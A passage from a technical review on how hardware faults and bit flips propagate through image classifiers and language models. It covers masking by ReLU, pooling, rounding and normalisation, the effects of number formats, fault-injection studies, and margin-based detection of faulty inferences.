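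This high share probably comes from the heavy use of a single multiplier. It performs 117,600 multiplications per image in the first layer alone, compared with 3,456 for one core of the GPU described above. Suppose that one multiplication in 10,000 triggers a certain fault, and that the multiplications are independent. Then about 29% of images would trigger the fault at least once on the GPU core, and practically every image would on the small chip. When a faulty unit does this much work, results differ between images mostly because of the number and position of the errors and what happens to them afterwards.

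### Defective processors in data centres

Real defects may not behave like simulated stuck-at faults, but data-centre operators have found processors that fail only on particular numbers. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes a processor core at Facebook that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, but correctly returned 142 for 1.1⁵².

Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* a similar case from the training of large language models at ByteDance. They traced wrong results on one GPU to matrix multiplication, which also makes up most of the computation in image classifiers, and repeated the same calculation about 920,000 times. Where the correct value was −8.58 × 10²⁰, the GPU occasionally returned a number close to zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. When they then scaled the two input matrices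 by various factors, errors occurred only in certain numerical ranges.

The reported overall error rate is 2 × 10⁻⁹, presumably per individual number in the output. It cannot be the share of failed repetitions, since even one failure in 920,000 would be about 10⁻⁶.

Zheng and colleagues ran matrix multiplications with inputs of different sizes on three defective GPUs. With 32-bit numbers, two of the GPUs made errors in every range of values. The third made errors only within specific bands, and its errors were very small, with an average deviation below 0.001. At ByteDance, the researchers have found that standard stress tests with artificial data miss more than 60% of defective GPUs, so they look for them by replaying the original training run with the same data.

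However, an instruction's input values are often not enough to explain a failure. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *ITHICA*, tested more than 3,000 Google servers with suspected or confirmed defects, using a tool that makes a program execute instructions twice and compares the results. The tool found errors on 100 servers. For a smaller group, they isolated the failing instructions and ran them in a loop for 100 hours on each core, using the same inputs that had failed before. Only one server failed again. Its nearly 18 million recorded errors were all in one type of multiplication and involved only about 1,330 different inputs. A second server failed only when a short sequence of other instructions ran first, and the rest did not fail in either test.

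Vavelidou and colleagues conclude that a particular input is neither necessary nor sufficient for an error, because the preceding instructions and the chip's electrical state also matter. They argue that defects of this kind are the most likely to get past factory tests, since a chip that always fails on the same numbers is easier to catch. Their own sample is also biased toward such defects, because a tool that compares two executions of an instruction cannot detect a fault that gives the same wrong answer both times, as a defect that depends only on the input would.

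For such chips, a table of faults and inputs would have to contain probabilities instead of zeros and ones. A simulated stuck-at fault gives the same result each time the same image runs under the same conditions, so one run is enough. On a defective chip, the same image may be classified correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next. Lei and colleagues trained a small language model 50 times with identical settings on their faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. Someone who ran each image once on that GPU could easily mistake chance for a difference between images.

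## How later arithmetic removes, shrinks or enlarges an error

After a fault corrupts a value, later operations compute with the wrong value. One of them may still return the result it would have returned for the correct value, which removes the error. Others shrink the error, enlarge it or copy it into many more values. The effect depends on the size of the error and on the other numbers in the operation, and both can change from image to image.

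### ReLU and max pooling

Suppose a fault adds 6 to the sum inside a neuron. If an image's correct sum is −10, the faulty sum is −4, and ReLU turns both into 0. If another image's correct sum is −2, the faulty sum is 4, so the neuron outputs 4 instead of 0. If the correct sum is 5, the faulty sum is 11, and the whole error passes through.

ReLU also limits errors that make a sum smaller, but not errors that make it larger. If a fault turns 5 into −1,000, the neuron outputs 0 instead of 5, so the error shrinks from 1,005 to 5.

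Max pooling keeps only the largest value in a small patch. From the values 9, 4, 2 and 7, it passes on the 9. If a fault raises the 4 to 8, the result is still 9. If another image fills the patch with 5, 4, 2 and 3, the same fault changes the result from 5 to 8. An error that lowers the largest value has a limited effect, because the second-largest value takes its place. If the 9 in the first patch drops to 0, the result is 7.

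Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each patch, so a very large wrong value always replaces the correct one. *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow* gives this as one reason why flipped bits in the results of additions harmed a traffic sign classifier more than flipped bits in the results of multiplications.

### Rounding and clipping

Accelerators that work with 8-bit numbers usually add up the products in 32 bits and then scale the sum down to 8 bits. Suppose the scaling divides by 16 and rounds to the nearest whole number. A sum of 100 gives 6.25, which rounds to 6. If a fault raises the sum to 103, the result is 6.44, which still rounds to 6, but if it raises the sum to 108, the result is 6.75, which rounds to 7.

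Whether rounding removes a small error depends on the correct sum. An error of 3 disappears when the correct sum is 100, because 100 and 103 both round to 6. It survives when the correct sum is 102, because 102 rounds to 6 and 105 rounds to 7. The surviving error is also larger, since one step of the rounded result represents 16 in the original sum. If the correct sums are evenly distributed, an error of 3 changes the result in 3 cases out of 16. An error of 16 or more always changes it.

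Clipping applies to results that don't fit into 8 bits. The largest signed 8-bit integer is 127, so any larger result becomes 127. If the correct result is 140, a fault that adds 160 has no effect, because 140 and 300 both become 127. If the correct result is 60, the same fault produces 220, which becomes 127, and the error shrinks from 160 to 67.

In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) saw the effect of this limit in two language models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B. They flipped bits in the 32-bit results of matrix multiplications. Where the model then scaled the result down to 8 bits, flipping a higher bit did more damage only up to a certain bit position.

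### Sums and normalisation

If an activation is off by 8 and its weight is 0.05, the neuron's sum changes by 0.4. That is a large change if the other products add up to 0.6 and a negligible one if they add up to 40. Average pooling, which some networks use instead of max pooling, also shrinks errors. In a patch of 16 values, an error of 8 in one of them changes the average by 0.5. But an error can also spread, since one wrong activation can make all 1,000 sums wrong in a fully connected layer of 1,000 neurons.

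Normalisation layers rescale a group of activations to keep them in a convenient range. A common version subtracts the group's mean from each value and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of the values' spread. The next table shows the effect on four values when a fault changes the last one from 3 to 103.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
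| Correct values, normalised | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Values with the error | 1 | 3 | 1 | 103 |
| Values with the error, normalised | −0.59 | −0.55 | −0.59 | 1.73 |

Normalisation reduces the wrong value to 1.73, close to its correct value of 1. However, the error raises the mean to 27 and the standard deviation to about 44, so normalisation also makes the three correct values wrong. The difference between 1 and 3, which the next layer needs, almost disappears.

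Xie and colleagues found that the parts of the two language models that feed into a normalisation layer were much more sensitive to errors than the other parts. In their account, a few unusually large values already dominate the mean and standard deviation in these models, and a large error acts as another such value. When the results go into a softmax instead, which turns scores into shares between 0 and 1, the error stays within that range.

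### Bit position and number format

Flipping a given bit of an 8-bit activation always changes the value by the same amount. *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) calculates this amount from the layer's bound, the largest magnitude its number format can represent. Flipping the top bit shifts the value by the whole bound, flipping the next bit shifts it by half the bound, and so on. With a bound of 6, flipping the top bit turns 1.5 into −4.5. The root-mean-square error from a random flip is the bound divided by √6, or about 41% of the bound, so a layer with twice the bound has errors twice as large.

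In 32-bit floating-point numbers, the size of the error also depends on the value. Below a magnitude of 2, flipping the top exponent bit multiplies an ordinary number by 2¹²⁸. For magnitudes of 2 or more, the flip goes the other way and shrinks the number to almost nothing:

| Correct value | Value after the top exponent bit flips |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 3.4 × 10³⁵ |
| 0.5 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 1 | infinity |
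| 1.5 | not a number |
| 3 | practically 0 |

An error like the one that turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸ survives for nearly every input. Geissler and colleagues measured the largest activations that ordinary images produced in each layer and found values below 45 in ResNet-50 and below 360 in VGG-16, another image classifier. If the erroneous value is positive, ReLU lets it through and max pooling selects it. In a sum, it dominates the other terms. Adding 40 to 1.7 × 10³⁸, for example, leaves it unchanged because a 32-bit floating-point number keeps only about seven significant digits. A single flip can therefore make a network give the same answer for nearly every image.

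Whether an error is masked can depend on signs and on the correct value. If the error makes the sum large and negative, ReLU returns 0 and the network loses one neuron's output, which is often harmless. A wrong weight causes no error when the activation it multiplies is zero, but a convolutional layer uses each weight at many positions, and an image rarely produces a zero at all of them.

In the networks that Geissler and colleagues examined, the top exponent bit was 0 in every weight. This bit accounted for 99.8% of the cases in which a single flipped bit in a weight of ResNet-50 changed the class. For activations, the share was 96.1%, because their values span a wider range that varies with the image, so flips in other exponent bits or the sign bit sometimes change the class too. Flips in the 23 mantissa bits never changed a class.

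In shorter formats, the size of the error a bit flip can cause depends mainly on the number of exponent bits. The 16-bit format float16 has five, and flipping the top one multiplies a small number by 65,536, so 0.5 becomes 32,768. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, keeps the eight exponent bits of the 32-bit format, so a flip in one of them can change a value by as large a factor as in a 32-bit number.

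### What fault injection has shown about error propagation

Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) studied this question in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* by simulating four image classifiers. ConvNet, a small network, sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, and AlexNet, CaffeNet and NiN sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The team used three floating-point number formats and three fixed-point formats, in which a set number of bits stands for the whole-number part. For each latch, a small store inside the arithmetic units, they flipped 3,000 random bits, one per run, and compared the top class with the fault-free one. They left out faults in control logic.

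The number format strongly affected how often a fault changed the class. In AlexNet, up to 7.19% of the faults did so with a 32-bit fixed-point format that had 21 bits for the whole-number part, against 0.38% with ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers. In CaffeNet, flipping one particular high bit changed the class in 26.65% of cases with the same fixed-point format. With a 32-bit version that had only 5 whole-number bits, this fell to 0.22%, because the same flip changes the number by 1/65,536 as much.

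Within a single format, the harmful errors were also mostly the large ones. In AlexNet with 16-bit floating-point numbers, 80% of the wrong values that changed the predicted class lay outside the range that the layer normally produces, compared with 9.67% of the wrong values that did no harm. Flips from 0 to 1 in high exponent bits were more harmful than flips from 1 to 0, just as bits stuck at 1 usually do more harm than bits stuck at 0.

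Li and colleagues compared the activations bit by bit and found that pooling or ReLU had removed 84.36% of the errors before the last layer. About 5.5% of the errors that reached the last layer changed the class. In AlexNet and CaffeNet, faults in the first two layers were much less harmful than faults in later ones. Both networks have a normalisation layer after each of these two layers, which rescales each activation according to its neighbours, and the distance between the faulty and the correct activations dropped sharply there. In NiN and ConvNet, which have no such layers, the distance stayed roughly level. These figures are averages over random faults, so the share of harmless faults may differ between images.

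A 2025 retrospective by Li and colleagues collects later estimates of how often a transient error changes the output. For networks that classify images or steer cars, the estimates range from about 0.09% to 1.6%. The studies used different faults and number formats, so these figures are weak evidence of which network is sturdier. The retrospective also describes BinFI, a tool based on the observation that in many networks, a larger error does at least as much harm as a smaller one in the same place. If flipping one bit changes the output, flipping a higher bit should change it too, so the tool can find the boundary between harmless and critical bits with few tests. It identified 99.56% of the critical bits. This boundary can differ between inputs, since another image may put a different value in the same place.

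In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) base their method on this dependence on the value. They flipped the same bit in activations of different sizes in one layer of ResNet8, a small image classifier. For some ranges of values the flip had almost no effect on accuracy, and for others accuracy collapsed. Their tool therefore divides each layer's values into intervals in which flipping a given bit causes errors of similar size. It concentrates tests on intervals that are common and whose outcome is hard to predict, then weights the results by how often each interval occurs.

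The team checked TreeFI against an exhaustive test of ResNet8 on 5,000 images, with 9,437,184 injected faults. TreeFI estimated the failure rates to within one percentage point from 34,934 injections, while an earlier statistical method that accounts for the bit but not the value interval needed 740,354. On larger networks, TreeFI needed up to 72.1 times fewer injections. The saving was smaller for weights than for activations, which vary more and differ between images. TreeFI still gives a failure rate for a layer and a bit, averaged over images.

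### Why an average cannot identify the image that fails

Huang and colleagues tried to predict the damage from random bit flips with a statistical model. It treats weights, activations and errors as independent random numbers that follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on zero. It also ignores the activation function. Each activation in the next layer is then a sum of m products, and its variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is

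variance of next activations ≈ m × variance of weights × variance of activations

The errors pass through the same weights, so

variance of next errors ≈ m × variance of weights × variance of errors

The variances of the errors and the activations grow by the same factor, so the relative error stays almost constant from layer to layer. The relative error is the model's measure of damage, defined as the standard deviation of the errors divided by that of the activations. For example, if m is 100 and the weights have a variance of 0.04, both variances are four times as large in the next layer and both standard deviations are twice as large. Activations of typical size 1 with errors of 0.1 become activations of size 2 with errors of 0.2, and the relative error remains 10%.

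Simulations of VGGNet-11 and ResNet-18 mostly agree with this. With one flipped bit per million, the relative error varied only a little across the layers, and the team attributes the variation to non-linear operations, which filter out some errors. This result is hard to reconcile with one explanation from the 2017 experiment, where ConvNet was the most vulnerable network and the researchers partly attributed this to its small number of layers. If the relative error is constant, depth alone should not matter. But ConvNet also lacks normalisation and classifies different photographs, so the comparison can't show whether depth affected its vulnerability.

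To get from the relative error to the predicted class, the model assumes a standard distance between the scores. For two classes, the probability that the class stays the same is

½ + ½ erf(1 / relative error)

where erf is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1. When the team ran a single image 10,000 times at each rate of bit flips, the version of the formula for many classes matched the results closely. With 10,000 different images it did not, because, as they write, it "fails to characterize the influence of image variations". They replaced it with an S-shaped curve fitted to a few measured points, which matched both experiments but no longer explains the result.

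One cause of the mismatch is that putting the average relative error into the two-class formula does not give the average probability of a changed class. Suppose the relative error is 0.2 for one image and 1 for another. The formula gives a probability of practically 0% for the first image and 7.9% for the second, so the average is 3.9%. For the average relative error of 0.6, it gives only 0.9%.

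Even a correct average would not identify which image fails, since an average of 3.9% could also mean that both images fail 3.9% of the time. The model contains no pixels or individual activations, so it cannot distinguish an image where a sum was at −10 when the error arrived from one where it was at −2. The model is still useful for planning experiments, because the relative error stabilizes after far fewer images than the accuracy does. The team also used the model to estimate accuracy at 32 bit-flip rates by simulating only four of them and flipping only top bits, which takes a sixteenth as many flips. These two shortcuts cut the simulation time by a factor of about 128.

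### Language models

A language model divides its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and, in the simplest setting, outputs the one with the highest score. Each step is therefore a classification with one class per token in the vocabulary, or 128,256 classes for Llama 3.2. The model then adds the chosen token to the text and calculates the next one. If an error changes a token, the wrong token becomes part of the input for all later steps.

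In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran six small language models on a GPU and flipped one bit in a register used by a randomly chosen instruction. On average, 21.7% of the runs crashed or produced at least one different token. Flips in low bits changed the text without a crash in less than 1% of runs, but for the top exponent bit the share reached 23.4% in GPT-2 and 24.2% in Llama 3.2. In one case, a flip of that bit turned an intermediate result of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷. Flips of the sign bit did far less harm, which the team attributes to later non-linear and normalisation steps. Errors in the output layer, which calculates the token scores, were the most likely to change the text because little arithmetic follows that could remove them.

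Huang, Di and Li (2026) ran the largest study of the separate stages, *Not All Errors Are Equal*. They tested three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters, from Microsoft, DeepSeek and Google, on thirteen tasks, including multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. In each run they flipped one bit in a float16 activation or weight, with ten random injections per prompt and setting. They distinguished three stages. In the prefill stage, the model processes the prompt and stores intermediate results in the key-value cache. It produces the first token of the answer in the first-token stage and the remaining tokens in the decode stage. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for flips in activations, averaged over the three models.

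| Task | No fault | Prefill | First token | Decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions, multiple choice) | 76.31 | 75.73 | 73.41 | 76.22 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 83.71 | 82.81 | 79.47 | 83.71 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 61.22 | 60.39 | 59.97 | 60.47 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 42.43 | 40.18 | 38.48 | 41.99 |

In ARC and BoolQ, the first token is the answer, so an error in a later step cannot change it. In the longer tasks, a wrong weight often did more harm than a wrong activation, because it affects every later step. A flipped weight in the prefill stage lowered programming accuracy to 38.23%, compared with 40.18% for a flipped activation.

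The prompt also influenced how much damage the errors did. When the team put ten worked examples before each ARC question instead of none, the accuracy of Microsoft's model with errors in the first-token stage rose from 78.46% to 81.76%, while its fault-free accuracy stayed fairly stable. In another test, they used a single mathematics problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth step of the answer. At most of these steps the answer remained correct almost every time, but at two of them accuracy fell by up to 10%. The researchers suspect that these two steps produce tokens on which the reasoning depends, such as numbers. The main experiment drew new random faults for each prompt, so it measured only the average damage.

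*Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) describes a mathematics problem in which a fault changed a plus sign to a minus sign in the second step, making the final result wrong. Across more than 13 million fault injections, performance fell by 1.65% on average in multiple-choice tasks and by 3.2% in tasks that require longer text. Faults did less harm when the models wrote out their reasoning, because the models sometimes recovered from a corrupted token along the way.

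Sun and colleagues also traced individual errors through the models. An error in an intermediate result first spread along one row of numbers, which belongs to one token, and the next normalisation layer then removed it. Normalisation can also spread an error, but only within one token, because these models normalise each token's numbers separately. A large error can therefore distort everything the model has calculated for one token and leave the other tokens intact. A wrong weight affects every token, so normalisation cannot contain it.

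The two effects also bear on a disagreement about the most sensitive step in these models, which compresses a long list of numbers back to its normal length at the end of each block. Huang and colleagues attribute its sensitivity to the compression, which concentrates the errors. *ReaLM* attributes it to the normalisation that follows. The second explanation fits better with another result in *ReaLM*. The last step of the attention part was also highly sensitive, and it feeds into a normalisation layer without shortening the list.

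Models recovered less well in number formats where a bit flip tends to cause a larger error. In float16, flipping the top exponent bit cut the accuracy of Microsoft's model on BoolQ to 62.79%, while flipping any other bit left it above 80%. Models with integer weights or activations recovered best, followed by float16, 32-bit floating point and bfloat16. A random flip is more likely to hit an exponent bit in bfloat16, where they make up 8 of the 16 bits, than in 32-bit floating point, where they make up 8 of 32.

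In some language models, the input also determines which weights are used. A mixture-of-experts model contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. A wrong weight in one expert has no direct effect on tokens that the router sends to other experts. Huang and colleagues found that such a model was more robust to flipped bits in its weights than a comparable ordinary model on ARC and BoolQ. Sun and colleagues found the opposite on multiple-choice questions, using a different model and two flipped bits per weight. They explain that errors from a faulty expert spread to other tokens in later layers and can make later routers choose different experts.

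## How close the decision was: the margin between the top two scores

An error that reaches the final scores changes the classification only if it overcomes the winning class's lead. Suppose the top two fault-free scores for an image are 9 for cat and 7 for dog. An error that raises the dog score by 3 changes the classification to dog. If another image scores 12 for cat and 7 for dog, the same error leaves the classification unchanged.

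### The condition for a changed class

Let s_w be the fault-free score of the winning class w, and s_r the score of a rival class r. The fault changes these scores by e_w and e_r, which can be positive, negative or zero. The rival overtakes the winner if s_r + e_r is greater than s_w + e_w, which is the same as

e_r − e_w > s_w − s_r

The fault changes the class if at least one rival gains more on the winner than the fault-free gap between their scores. If the gain equals the gap, the scores tie and the outcome depends on how the software breaks ties.

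The margin M is the smallest of these gaps, the one between the highest and second-highest scores. A rival must gain at least M on the winner to replace it, but a gain larger than M is not always enough. The first image has a margin of 2, yet an error that raises the car score by 5 does not change the classification, because car trails by 7.

If every score moves by less than M/2, the rival gains less than M on the winner, so the class stays the same. The limit cannot be higher, because the two classes can tie when scores move by exactly M/2. For example, they tie at 8 if cat falls from 9 and dog rises from 7.

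*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves this guarantee for slightly altered images. The key step depends only on the scores, so it applies to hardware errors too. It also shows that the class cannot change while the sum of the absolute changes in the scores is below M. A fault that alters only one score must therefore move it by at least M to change the class, as the flipped weight in the small network above did for the input (3, 4).

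### The direction of the error

In the first image, an error that raises the cat score by 3 widens cat's lead over dog, and one that raises both scores by 3 leaves the lead unchanged. An error of the same size that raises the dog score or lowers the cat score changes the class.

The effect of an error inside the network also depends on its sign. Suppose a neuron in the second-to-last layer feeds the cat score with a weight of 2 and the dog score with a weight of 0.5. An error of δ in its activation then changes cat's lead over dog by 1.5δ. Positive errors of any size widen cat's lead. If cat leads by 6, only errors below −4 put dog ahead.

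*DeepVigor* (Ahmadilivani, Taheri and colleagues, 2023) calculates such thresholds for each neuron and each input. In a tiny example network, errors below −5.39 at one neuron change the class, and all others are harmless. The paper then compares the thresholds across many images. If the threshold is −5.39 for one image and −2 for another, an error of −6 changes the class of both, an error of −1 changes neither, and an error of −3 changes only the second. The paper calls the range where the outcome differs between images "semi-vulnerable".

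In tests on six networks, the ranges were 99.9% to 100% accurate, even for images that the team had not used to calculate them. This accuracy applies to errors in the clearly harmful and clearly harmless ranges, not to those in the semi-vulnerable range, where an error's effect depends on the input.

### How far a fault can move the scores

The guarantee is useful only if there is a known limit on how far a fault can move the scores. Multiplying all the weights and biases of the last layer by 100 makes every margin 100 times as large, but it also enlarges any error from an earlier layer by the same factor. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with a known limit on how fast their scores can change, makes the same point about altered images: unless this limit is known and small, "a large margin says nothing about robustness".

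Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, derive a limit for wrong weights. If every weight in the last layer is off by at most ε, the gap between any two classes changes by at most

2ε × (sum of the activations entering the last layer)

With an ε of 0.1, the margin changes by at most 4 for an image whose activations add up to 20, and by at most 12 for one whose activations add up to 60. A margin of 5 therefore guarantees that the first image keeps its class, but not the second. If the wrong weights are in an earlier layer, the limit is still proportional to the activations entering that layer, with a factor that depends on the later weights. The input therefore affects both the margin and how much an error can change it.

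These limits assume that all the weights are wrong in the worst possible direction. A single wrong weight in the last layer changes only one score, by the weight's error times one activation, which is usually far less than the limits.

### Small margins and changed classes in experiments

Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Selective Protection for CNN Resilience*, measured how well an image's margin predicts its vulnerability. They tested seven ImageNet classifiers with 8-bit activations on 40,000 photographs. They ran each network 1,000 times on every photograph it classified correctly, flipping one random bit of one activation in each run. They calculated the margins from softmax probabilities, so the margins lie between 0 and 1.

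For 1,000 images classified by AlexNet, the ranking by margin and the ranking by how often a fault changed the class had a correlation of −0.93, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. The probability of the winning class alone was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of −0.87. A probability of 50% is a comfortable lead if hundreds of other classes share the rest, but not if one other class has 45%.

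Mahmoud and colleagues used this relationship to decide which images to run twice. After each run, the chip compares the margin with a threshold. If the margin is lower, the chip runs the image again, and a different result reveals an error. Catching 90% of the changed classes meant rerunning 17% of the images on average across the networks, and only 9% for ResNet-50. When they used the winning class's probability instead of the margin, the average was 31%.

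Catching the last few changed classes took much more computation, because some flips changed the class of images with large margins. Reruns alone could catch nearly all the changes only by repeating nearly every image. The team therefore also duplicated the most fragile feature maps, the grids of activations that individual filters produce. Duplication alone took 62% more multiplications on average to catch 90% of the changed classes. Reruns and duplication together caught 99.78% with about 48% more multiplications, and with about 21% more in ResNet-50.

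To find the fragile feature maps, the researchers also had to count errors that weaken a classification without changing it. In one of their examples, an error lowers the probability of "car" from 83% to 58% and raises that of "truck" from 11% to 36%. The class is still "car", but its lead has shrunk from 72 percentage points to 22. The researchers measured how much each flip changed the network's confidence in the correct class, which let them rank the feature maps with about a third as many fault injections as they needed when counting changed classes.

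### A margin threshold for permanent faults

Running an image twice can reveal a temporary bit flip, but a stuck bit would normally corrupt both runs in the same way. Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues (2025), in *DOC*, therefore used the margin to test the hardware. They simulated 4,160 random stuck-at faults, one at a time, each inverting one bit of one 32-bit floating-point weight in ResNet-20. They split the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at random into 8,000 for setting thresholds and 2,000 for checking them, repeated this ten times, and averaged the results.

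A first check adds up the outputs of each convolutional layer during a run. It stops the run if a sum lies more than six standard deviations above the fault-free mean of the layer with the highest sums. The faulty runs divided as follows:

| Result of the first check | Class unchanged | Class changed |
|---|---|---|
| Run stopped | 1.04% | 2.15% |
| Run continued | 96.77% | 0.03% |

The check therefore caught about 98.6% of the critical inferences. These came from faults in the top exponent bit, which Turco and colleagues call easy to detect. The other 1.4% came from hard-to-detect faults, whose layer sums look normal.

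Among the runs with hard faults, only those with a small margin between the two highest scores departed from the fault-free class. The researchers therefore searched for the margin threshold that best separated harmful runs from harmless ones. When a margin does not exceed this threshold, the chip runs test images whose fault-free classes are known, and a wrong answer reveals the fault. The margin was at or below the threshold for 5.5% of the images.

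The results depend on the number of test images. The last column follows from the team's formula for a fault-free chip, on which 5.525% of the images still trigger the test.

| Test images | Critical inferences caught | Critical faults caught | Extra runs on a healthy chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first check only) | 98.53% | 17.22% | 0% |
| 1 | 99.11% | 51.32% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 99.62% | 86.75% | 27.6% |
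| 21 | 99.67% | 92.50% | 116% |

With all 21 test images, the method requires more computation than running every image twice. The "moderate computational overhead" in the abstract applies only to smaller sets. Coverage hardly improves beyond nine test images.

The abstract also gives the hard-to-detect faults as 1.4% of all critical faults, but the body of the paper calculates this percentage from critical inferences. Counted by fault, most were hard to detect. In the 2,000 images used for checking, 645 faults changed the class of at least one image, and the first check found only 17.22% of them, or about 111. If these 111 faults account for all the critical inferences that the check caught, each changed the class of about 80% of the images on average, while the other 534 each changed the class of only about one image in 400. Most of the critical faults were therefore harmless for nearly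 every image, and the margin is a useful warning for these faults.

### Errors too large for any margin

The margin does not protect against an error much larger than any ordinary score, such as those that exponent flips can cause in 32-bit networks. *Estimating Vulnerability of All Model Parameters in DNN* (Zhang, Itsuji and colleagues, 2022) found that, excluding 0-to-1 flips in exponent bits, 99.9996% of bit flips in a 32-bit ResNet-18 left its accuracy unchanged.

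*Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures* (Laskar, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) compares errors caused by hardware faults with networks' ordinary mistakes, and its results also suggest that some faults change the classification even when the margin is wide. The researchers flipped single random bits in the layer outputs of 30 networks and sorted the classes by how a self-driving car should react to them. Mistaking a bus for a cab is not safety-critical, because the car would brake for either, but mistaking a man for a mushroom is.

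For ImageNet, fewer than 10% of the networks' ordinary mistakes were safety-critical, compared with about 26% of the class changes caused by faults. The reported ratio between the two shares was 4.1 for ImageNet and 2.3 for CIFAR-100. Most ordinary mistakes were between similar things. One network confused apples with mushrooms and pears, for example, whereas faults changed a classification from baby to snail. If faults changed only close decisions, the new class would usually be the runner-up, which is often something similar. The higher share of unrelated classes suggests that many faults caused errors large enough to overcome a clear lead.

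Laskar and colleagues also injected faults separately into runs on correctly classified and misclassified images. Averaged over the 12 ImageNet networks, the flips left the class unchanged in 98.1% of the runs on correctly classified images and 98.2% of the runs on misclassified ones, even though misclassified images tend to have smaller margins and so should change class more often.

This result seems to contradict the correlation of −0.93 that Mahmoud and colleagues found, but their networks used 8-bit activations. A wrong 8-bit value can't go outside the format's range, so the errors stay small enough for the margin to matter. Floating-point networks can have a similar limit. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) proposes restricting the range of values in selected layers. In its example, a fault in one neuron raises the score of label B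 above that of the correct label A, and the restriction shrinks the error enough that A has the higher score again.

In a floating-point network, a range limit reduces an enormous error to an ordinary one, and the margin then helps determine whether that error changes the class. In an 8-bit network, fault-free values already use the whole range, so adding a range check would catch few errors.

### Small margins that survive

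A low-margin image keeps its class if the error favours the winner or is too small to close the gap. In the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, correctly classified images with a margin below 0.01 changed class in 11.9% of the faulty runs on average, and in 18% for ResNet-50, compared with an average below 1% over all images. A small margin made a change at least ten times as likely, yet about 88% of the flips were harmless. If every flip had shifted the lead by more than the margin, and had been equally likely to raise or lower it, about half would have changed the class. The much lower share shows that most flips had almost no effect on the gap between the top two scores.

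Low-margin inputs are more vulnerable on average over many faults, but a low margin does not predict what one particular fault does to one particular image. About 90% of the images that Turco and colleagues flagged as low-margin changed class under at least one fault, but these made up only 66.89% of all the images that changed class. The rest had margins above the threshold. The method can still work without flagging them because a permanent fault stays in place. Each of the 645 critical faults changed the class of at least one flagged image, so a test triggered by one image can reveal a fault that would have changed the class of another.

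### A margin measured on a damaged chip

In use, the chip can calculate the margin only from its own scores, which the fault may have changed. When a rival r overtakes the original winner w, its new lead over w is

(e_r − e_w) − (s_w − s_r)

When a fault changes the class, the new margin cannot be larger than the new winner's lead over the original one. If the original winner led by 0.5 and a rival gains 0.8 on it, the rival wins with a margin of at most 0.3. A small error that changes the class therefore leaves a small margin, which explains why the critical runs in the ResNet-20 experiment had low margins even though the scores came from faulty hardware.

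A large error can give the wrong class a very wide margin. Turco and colleagues avoid this problem because their first check stops most such runs. They report flagging nearly the same share of images with a hardware fault present (5.5%) as without one (5.525%). That is weak evidence that the margins stay intact, because most of the faults barely changed the scores.

A fault may also be visible in the other scores. *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) describes a digit classifier that misread a handwritten 5 as a 7 after a random bit flip in one of its parameters. When the undamaged network recognises a 7, the score for 6 is usually the lowest, but in the faulty run it was among the highest. The pattern of scores still looked more like the one for a 5.

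The team trained a small second network to recognise such patterns from all the classifier's scores. They rescaled the scores first so that the second network could not rely on abnormally large values alone. Each simulated fault flipped one bit of a weight or bias stored in a 16-bit fixed-point format, which keeps the magnitude of a wrong parameter within 32. Across five image classifiers, the second network was correct on 89.7% to 96.4% of the runs. It had only 0.3% to 1.1% as many parameters as the classifier it monitored.

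Half of the runs in this test were misclassifications caused by faults, which are far rarer in practice. The false alarm rate, between 2.6% and 12.0% depending on the classifier, therefore matters more in use than the overall accuracy. The rate could also be higher in use, because the team left out the images that the undamaged classifier gets wrong (5% to 19% across the five classifiers), and difficult images may also produce unusual patterns of scores. Cano-Páez and colleagues recommend reloading the parameters and running the image again after an alarm, but this does not help if the memory cell itself is stuck.

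## Faults in control structures and faults in data

The errors in the previous sections all began with a wrong number, such as a weight, product or activation. A fault in a control structure can leave every stored number intact and still spoil the result, for example by making the chip read the wrong weight or write a correct score to the wrong place. Sraw and Deepak (2021), who injected faults into a neural network accelerator built on an FPGA, argue that a fault in data harms the results for only some inputs, while a fault in a control structure harms them for all inputs alike.

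### The argument and the experiment behind it

Sraw and Deepak observe that every operation depends on control structures. A wrong weight affects only the sums that use it, but the chip cannot calculate anything without instructions, addresses and a schedule. They add that later arithmetic can remove an error in a number, as when ReLU turns a wrong negative sum into 0, but cannot make up for a missing or wrong instruction. If both claims are true, the image does not influence what a control fault does. Sraw and Deepak believe this based on what they observed, but they did not study what proportion of faults depends on the input.

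The claim would be useful if it were true, because a single test image would reveal every harmful control fault, whereas detecting a fault in data might take thousands.

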